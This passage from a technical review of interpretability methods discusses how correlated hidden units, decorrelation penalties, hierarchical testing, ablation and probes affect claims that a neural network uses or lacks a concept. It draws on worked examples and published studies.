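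Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtracted the scores for shuffled outcomes from the real ones. After this correction, the androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, had a clearly positive score, while the score of TP53, a gene involved in many processes, became negative. They also trained P-NET on data from four kinds of cancer. The correlations between the cancers' importance scores fell from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47 after the correction. Removing a shared bias should lower the correlations, but subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower them somewhat.

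### Testing groups before single units

If correlated units can't be told apart, a researcher can make a claim about the group instead. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), published in October, introduces a method for this called CUTTIE. It works as follows:

1. Use one part of the data to arrange a layer's units in a tree. The whole layer is at the top, single units are at the bottom, and strongly correlated units share a branch.
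2. Use separate data to test whether a group carries information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer provides. To do this, predict both the target and the group's activations from the remaining units, and check whether the prediction errors correlate.
3. If the group passes, test its two branches in the same way. If it fails, stop there.

A group passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 times its share of the layer's units. In a layer of 32 units, the cutoff is 0.05 for the whole layer and about 0.0016 for a single unit. If the individual tests are valid, this keeps the chance of making any false claim in the tree at or below 5%.

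The simulations for CUTTIE use artificial DNA sequences and a layer of 32 units that each detect one short pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affect the target. In one simulation, some of the units that detect these patterns are paired with a unit that has a correlation of 0.5 with them but carries no information of its own. Testing each unit separately also selects these uninformative partners, and with enough data it produces at least one false positive in almost every run. With CUTTIE, the share of runs with any false positives stays near 5%.

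In another simulation, four pairs of informative units have a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. Subtracting what its partner predicts leaves each unit with only 19% of its variance, compared with 75% at a correlation of 0.5. This small remainder makes single units hard to detect. With activations, CUTTIE needs at least 2,000 sequences to find them reliably. But even with 200 sequences, it almost always finds the pair or a unit within it. A method that tests only single units against all the others needs 2,000 sequences to do the same.

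If two units are exact copies, neither adds information beyond the other, so neither can pass the test alone, no matter how large the sample is and even if the network depends on both. The paper therefore warns that a failed test is not evidence that a unit carries no information.

The selection also depends on which other units are in the comparison. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.5, the researchers also tested relevance scores, which measure how much the network uses each unit. Using these scores excludes units that the network ignores, including some informative ones. With enough data, CUTTIE then selects uninformative units correlated with the excluded informative ones, because they are the best remaining substitutes. This is correct by the method's definition, but it would be wrong to conclude that the selected units' patterns affect the target.

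In a real network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in different cell types, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units. Many responded to patterns that known regulatory proteins recognise in the expected cell types. This is encouraging, although researchers know the right answer only in simulations.

### Units that are active together

The studies above concern which unit to credit. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for a link between correlation and how easy a unit is to interpret. Their interpretability index for a unit is the average visual similarity, measured by a separate network, between the five images that most activated it. A related automatic test agreed moderately well with human judgements (AUC up to 0.71) on whether people could predict a unit's response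 in early layers.

In an early layer of 256 units in a ResNet50 image classifier, the more a unit was active together with others, the lower its interpretability index tended to be, a statistically significant association. Klindt and colleagues suggest that a unit which is often active alone has to represent the input by itself, which pushes it towards representing something meaningful.

This is the most direct observational support for decorrelation, but it doesn't show that lowering correlation would raise the index. Low selectivity could cause both high correlation and a low index. A unit that responds weakly to almost every image will tend to rise and fall with the rest of the layer, and its top five images may have little in common. A decorrelation penalty can lower such a unit's correlations without making it more selective, for instance by subtracting other units' signals from it.

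Their measure of shared activity is also quite different from the correlations that such a penalty targets, because it correlates one unit with the average of all the others. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.9 with one other unit and is uncorrelated with the remaining 254. If all the units have equal variance and the others are uncorrelated among themselves, the unit's correlation with the average is only about 0.06. A layer could therefore be full of near-duplicate pairs, which is the worst case for a sparse probe, and still show little shared activity on this measure.

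Klindt and colleagues added the standardised activations of two units and checked whether the sum had a higher index than either unit alone. This happened slightly more often, or to a greater degree, for correlated pairs, but some uncorrelated pairs also combined into a very interpretable direction. The meaning of those uncorrelated pairs lies in the sum, but they have no correlation for a penalty to remove. Klindt and colleagues conclude that interpretability and decorrelation are distinct.

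### What a decorrelation penalty would change

None of these studies checked a network trained with a decorrelation penalty, and the penalty experiments described earlier did not test whether repeated selection would pick the same units. The closest result is Fortelny and Bock's finding that dropout made importance scores more reproducible, but it did so by spreading credit over copies, which is the opposite of what a decorrelation penalty is meant to do.

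Some of the checks would improve almost automatically. Recall that when units don't correlate in a least-squares probe's data, each weight is independent of the other units. With a penalty of strength λ and units of variance 1, a unit whose covariance with the concept is c gets a weight of this size:

with an L1 penalty: |c| − λ, or zero if that is negative

with an L2 penalty: |c| ÷ (1 + λ)

The L1 and L2 formulas rank the units in the same order. The two units from the start of this section would get L1 weights of 0.40 and 0.39 instead of 0.40 and 0, and a small change in the data would barely change these weights. If a penalised network passed both the correlation check and the L1–L2 check, that would confirm that the penalty had reduced correlation, but not that any unit's label was right.

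Even this improvement depends on conditions that the hallucination study would not meet. Its probe selected from 348,160 units using at most 2,000 questions per collection, so many units would correlate by chance in the sample even if they were unrelated in general. The probe also combined units from all 34 layers. A penalty applied within each layer would not prevent correlations between units in different layers, which often carry much of the same information. Finally, a penalty that removes correlations on the training data may not remove them on questions about biomedicine.

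Decorrelating the units may not improve the remaining checks. It doesn't make the network rely on a selected unit, or make the same unit matter for both trivia and biomedicine. It also doesn't guarantee a stable selection. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units and represents a concept as their equally weighted sum. Each unit then has a correlation of 0.1 with the concept. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, chance shifts each correlation by about 0.03, so if an L1 probe keeps only eight units, which eight it keeps depends on chance. A second sample would usually give a set with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.04 to the first, even though the units are uncorrelated and a probe using all 100 would read the concept perfectly.

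## Interventions: when single units support claims about what a model uses or lacks

An unstable choice of units invalidates some claims about a model but not others. If two nearly identical units both detect pets, a researcher who finds either one can correctly report that the model represents pets. But the researcher can't conclude that the model depends on that unit, or that the model lacks a concept just because no single unit detects it. The table lists four claims in order of difficulty.

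| Claim | Evidence from single units that can be enough | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This unit responds to the concept | Its activations on varied inputs with and without the concept | Inputs that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it |
| The model represents the concept | One unit that predicts the concept on new inputs | Tests of other units and directions, before anyone says that the concept belongs to this unit |
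| The model uses the concept | Ablating the unit disrupts behaviour that needs the concept, and ablating comparable units doesn't | Ablation of groups and directions, if ablating the unit changes nothing |
| The model lacks the concept | None | Tests of the whole layer, of behaviour and of the search method itself |

### A unit responds to a concept

Decorrelation adds little to this claim, which is about one unit and doesn't depend on how many others behave the same way. The researcher needs to know how often the concept is present when the unit is active (specificity) and how often the unit is active when the concept is present (sensitivity). Sensitivity is harder to measure. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade specificity for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but found no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale because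 unbiased text about a concept is difficult to generate.

A unit's inactivity is also only limited evidence that it never responds to a concept. If it stays inactive on 300 randomly chosen examples, a researcher can be 95% confident that it responds to fewer than 1% of such examples, but a rare variety of the concept could still activate it.

The examples may also share features other than the intended concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) imagines a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects. Anything that seems to detect basketballs in that collection may be detecting orange instead.

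A recent search for selective units shows how much the score matters. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for units that respond to a single diagnosis code in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. They used data from emergency departments and measured how much information each of the model's 2,304 units carried about each code. They then scored each pair by its surprisal:

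surprisal = −log(share of units that carry at least as much information about the code)

A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. In each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the unit-code pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity. The result was statistically significant in two tasks, with selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62. They conclude that moderately selective units can emerge without special training, but they found none that responded almost exclusively to one code.

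That is fair evidence that selective units exist, but the score depends on rank, so the best unit for a code gets the maximum surprisal of 7.74 even if it carries very little information about the code. The significance test also assumes that the units' information scores are independent, which doesn't hold when units are correlated.

### The model represents the concept

One good detector is enough to show that a layer contains information about a concept, whether or not other units duplicate it. The researcher should still check that training produced the detector. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes earlier work in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after a network's weights were randomized. Running a unit search on an untrained copy of the network gives a similar check. If the search finds a "sky" unit there too,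 the unit may only be responding to the colour blue.

The claim that concepts belong to single units is much more controversial. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. He concludes that the evidence that single units meet either condition is weak.

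Freiesleben mainly criticizes Network Dissection. Even the best example units shown by Bau and colleagues had an IoU of only 0.3 with their concepts, and about three quarters of the concepts in the dataset matched no unit in ResNet. Some concepts matched many units, with up to 37 labelled "airplane". In the later ablation experiments, as he reads the results, the class most affected by removing a unit lost about 8% of its accuracy on average. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's recognition of airplanes.

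An IoU of 0.3 is not as poor as it looks, because when two regions of equal size have that score, their overlap covers 46% of each. The inference about airplanes is even weaker because it ignores redundancy. Removing one of 37 similar units can be harmless even if removing all of them is not.

On the other side, Freiesleben describes Olah and colleagues (2020) as perhaps the strongest proponents of unit-level representation. He says they hold that units store individual concepts and that the arithmetic between units can be read as reasoning with those concepts. He also cites the philosopher Tim Räz, who finds the evidence compelling but wants researchers to combine several methods. Bau and colleagues' rotation test is still the best support for unit-level representation, because low overlap scores don't explain why the rotated units matched fewer concepts.

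Duede (2023) raises a different objection in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. He distinguishes a functional sense of representation, in which an internal state helps to produce behaviour, from a relational sense, in which a part of the model corresponds to a part of the world. He accepts the functional sense but sees no good reason to assign each unit a specific relational meaning, because every unit may help encode everything. Adding one training example or just retraining the network can change what every unit contributes.

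This is a good reason not to assume that units have meanings, but it doesn't rule out finding some that do. Duede's distinction also limits what ablation can show. In the imagined X-ray model, a unit that responds to one hospital's markings represents something in the functional sense because it helps produce the diagnosis, even though it doesn't correspond to lung opacity.

### How neurons compare with learned features

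If concepts lie along directions, sparse autoencoders should find better units of analysis than the network's own neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained an autoencoder with about a million latents on the model's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

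A low correlation rules out a neuron dedicated to the concept, but not one that responds to the concept among other things. Suppose a latent fires on one word in 1,000, and a neuron fires on those words and on nine other equally rare kinds of word. The neuron fires every time the latent does, but their correlation is only about 0.31.

Templeton and colleagues also directly examined random samples of 50 neurons and 50 latents. The neurons looked much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts. In a larger test, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and 100 random latents and used them to predict new activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents, which also scored higher for specificity.

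These results favour latents as objects to label, unsurprisingly, because training made them sparse. Latents are poorer evidence about what the model lacks. Templeton and colleagues call their set of latents incomplete, and their autoencoders reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but not all of it. In the largest autoencoder, with 34 million latents, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words). The model could still represent a concept that has no latent, in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

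### The model uses the concept

Ablation can directly support the claim that a model uses a unit, but only if the researcher says beforehand which result would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to make a vague hypothesis testable. The hypothesis that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, and finding some selective neurons doesn't show that they matter. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating a curve detector will harm the recognition of round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. It is paired with a rival hypothesis that removing a mixed direction for curves will do more harm than removing any single unit.

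*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports something close to this comparison. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some hidden units use a readable formula to combine two numbers between 0 and 1, P and Q. The formula is either P × Q ("P and Q") or P × (1 − Q) ("P and not Q"). One pair of units in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo".

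If any unit should pass an ablation test, it is one whose formula and label are both known. But removing its contribution, or inverting its second input, changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms, and 0.001 nats changes perplexity by about 0.1%.)

Oskin then removed the whole direction that distinguishes function words from content words. For a direction d of length 1, the calculation is:

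new activations = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the layer's output, and h · d measures how far it points along d. Removing this direction increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a second unit, which tracked sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each distinction, so no single unit is necessary, and that researchers who ablate only units will underestimate what the model uses.

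Redundancy can produce both results. Suppose that 100 units output the same signal and the next layer averages them. Zeroing one unit weakens the signal by 1%. If the loss grows with the square of the error, zeroing one unit raises the loss by a ten-thousandth as much as zeroing all 100 would. Removing the direction of length 1 that has a weight of 0.1 on every unit deletes the signal from all of them at once.

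However, the factor of 148 compares the direction with a random one, so it doesn't measure how much more the direction matters than the unit. The factor could also be large simply because a random direction usually captures very little of a layer's variation, and removing any direction along which the activations vary strongly might do far more damage. A random direction that captured the same variance would be a fairer baseline. The damage was also only 1.6 times as concentrated at function words, compared with 4.2 times for the sentence-boundary direction at its own positions, so the sentence-boundary result is more convincing.

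Ablating groups of units gave similar evidence of redundancy. Removing the logic units from one layer at a time produced loss increases that sum to about 3.5 nats, while removing them all together raised the loss by 5.16 nats. But removing an equal number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase isn't specific to logic units. Studies therefore need a matched baseline, such as the random units in the hallucination-neuron and topographic-training experiments.

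### A network with known answers

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, built a network in which they knew each hidden unit's role in advance. They trained ten small networks, each to recognise one handwritten digit with two hidden units, and joined them into one network with 20 hidden units. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same size trained on all ten digits together.

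Hintze and Adami measure relay information, which is the information about the digit that passes from the image through a chosen set of units to the answer, given the state of the remaining units. Conditioning on the remaining units excludes a unit that copies another without affecting the output. To find the important units, they start with all 20 and repeatedly drop the one whose removal loses the least relay information.

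In the assembled network, the method found the correct pair for each digit, apart from some noise. In the ordinary network, many units that relayed information weren't individually essential, which suggests that others carried the same information. In the assembled network, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage from removing sets of units, compared with at least 45% in the ordinary one. So the measure tracks what the networks use, but less well when the information is spread out.

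Hintze and Adami also point out that an ablation can damage a network without removing information. Their units output values between −1 and 1. A unit that always outputs 1 carries no information about the digit, but fixing it at −1 could change many answers. Replacing the unit's activation with its average would avoid this error, because the average is 1 and nothing would change.

Exaggerated interventions have a related weakness. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent is labeled correctly and can influence the output. But the latent never reaches such activations without intervention, so the test doesn't establish how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

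### Three concepts in two uncorrelated units

Even perfect decorrelation leaves unit-level searches open to a more basic failure. Recall the independent concepts A and B, each present half the time, and the third concept that is present when exactly one of them is. With C for the third, the combinations are:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose three binary features A, B and C are pairwise uncorrelated, and C is the XOR of A and B. Any two determine the third, so if a layer has one unit for each feature, removing one of those units loses no information.

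Zeroing the C unit may still change the network's answers. If the output layer reads C directly from that unit, the network will answer "no" every time, even though the other two units still determine the right answer. If the later layers instead compute C from A and B, the answers won't change. The ablation therefore tests how the later layers obtain C, not what the ablated layer contains.

The units for B and C also form what Hintze and Adami call an encrypted set. Together they determine A, but neither alone carries any information about A, so removing either one removes all the information the pair had about A. When there is also a separate A unit, every unit looks dispensable at first, and the set their procedure finally selects can depend on which unit it removes first. They considered such redundant sets too rare to justify a slower search through every possibility.

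Now remove the C unit, leaving a layer with only A and B. Unit A is active on half of the inputs with C and half of those without it, so its selectivity for C is zero, and the same is true of unit B. A least-squares linear probe for C gives both units a weight of zero. No linear threshold can classify more than three of the four cases correctly. But a non-linear probe succeeds every time, because:

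C = A + B − 2AB

The next layer can do the same with two ReLU units, one for A − B and one for B − A. Real networks easily learn harder versions. Oskin trained small networks to detect whether an odd number of input bits are 1, which for two bits is the XOR problem. With a single layer of ordinary units, they reached at least 75% accuracy with six bits, and with his logic units they reached that accuracy with eight.

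In this layer, C is encoded in whether units A and B agree. They always agree when C is absent, giving a correlation of 1, and always disagree when C is present, giving a correlation of −1. The two cases cancel over the whole dataset, so the overall correlation is zero. A search for a C unit fails even though the layer is fully decorrelated.

### The model lacks the concept

To claim that a layer lacks a concept, a researcher needs to test the whole layer, starting with probes that can use every unit. If a linear probe fails, the researcher should try a non-linear one, since no linear probe can find the concept in the two-unit layer. A more flexible probe tests the claim more strictly because it has more ways to find the concept.

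However, a flexible probe may succeed by computing the answer itself. Raw pixels determine whether a photograph contains a dog, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle learn to detect dogs from the pixels alone. To check for this, a researcher can use a control task, which gives the same inputs arbitrary labels, much as Antverg and Belinkov did with words, and see whether the probe learns those equally well. In the two-unit layer there are 16 ways to label the four combinations of A and B. A flexible probe can learn all 16, and a linear one can learn every labelling except C and its opposite. The flexible probe's success with C therefore shows that the layer distinguishes the four combinations, but not that the network has already computed C. It would be wrong to claim that the layer lacks the information, though it may not yet have made C explicit.

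To claim that a model doesn't use a concept, the researcher should remove the directions that carry it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If a newly trained probe can still find the concept, the removal was incomplete. In the two-unit layer, no single direction predicts C, so there is nothing to remove. Deleting unit A would also destroy C, so it would be hard to tell which loss caused any change in behaviour.

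A model's behaviour can refute the claim that it lacks a concept, even without probes. If the network reliably reports C for new inputs, and all its information passes through the two-unit layer, that layer must contain C in some form. Failure on the task is less informative, because the model may represent C without using it there. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn against reading too much into latents for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

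The search method also needs a positive control, a concept that the researcher knows is present. Hintze and Adami's assembled network provides one for relay information. But the control must be encoded in a similar way to the concept under investigation. In the two-unit layer, a search for selective units always finds A and B, so it passes a control based on them, but it misses C. The control should also be about as rare as the concept under investigation and have as many examples.

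Trained networks can fail such a control too. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers the selectivity of an image network's units. For each unit they compute:

selectivity index = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

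In a network trained on CIFAR-10, lowering the average class selectivity index from 0.22 to roughly 0.01 reduced accuracy by only about 2%. At that level, a typical unit responds just 2% more strongly to its top class than to the rest. Someone searching the hidden layers for class-selective units would find almost none and might conclude that the network doesn't represent the classes, although it recognises them nearly as well as before. In a larger network trained on 200 classes, lowering the index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Raising the index reduced accuracy at every strength tested.

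These experiments show that networks can do without selective units. Ablation can't establish this, because it removes units from a network that learned to rely on their presence. Ordinary networks may still use their selective units. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may help later layers to separate the classes, as they do for C in the example. If so, a decorrelation penalty could remove some of the information that we would look for before claiming a network lacks it.

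Even together, these tests support only a limited conclusion, such as "no probe of this kind predicted the concept from layer 12 with more than 55% accuracy on these inputs, though one predicted a comparable concept with 90% accuracy". That is much more useful than reporting that no unit had a matching label.

### From a decorrelated model to an ordinary one

If a second copy of a model is trained with a decorrelation penalty, findings about its individual units may not apply to the original. The penalty changes what the network learns, so the two models may divide the same information among their units differently.

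In a variation on the example, A is present half the time, C occurs in 10% of inputs independently of A, and B is present when exactly one of A and C is. An ordinary network might have one unit for A and one for B, which correlate at 0.8 because A and B agree on 90% of inputs. A penalised network can avoid the correlation by storing A and C instead. Both layers contain the same information, since any two of the concepts determine the third. But a researcher who carried over findings from the penalised network would wrongly conclude that the original has a C detector and no B detector.

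Leavitt and Morcos found evidence that a penalty on units can do more than move the same class information onto other axes, although their penalty acted on selectivity and not on correlation. They compared layers using a distance that is unaffected by rotations and other invertible linear changes. Networks trained with the penalty were further from ordinary networks than from one another, and the difference grew with the penalty's strength. They also searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers.

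The training task can change units just as much. When Oskin trained his logic units on the odd-or-even problem, the share that combined both of their inputs jumped from under 1% to about 48% when the networks learned to solve it. In the language model, the corresponding signal in the first layer faded throughout training. A finding about what such units do in one trained network therefore may not hold in another with the same design.

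Whitening a finished model's activations does not change the model. If the transformation is invertible, the whitened units contain the same information as the original ones. Each whitened unit then corresponds to a known direction in the original layer, so a researcher can test a finding about that unit by removing the direction from the original model. A finding from a separately trained model, however, is only a hypothesis about the original until someone repeats the probes and ablations there.

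If people use the decorrelated model itself, its labels need to be right only for that model, so transfer is no longer a problem. A claim that the model lacks a concept still needs all the same tests.
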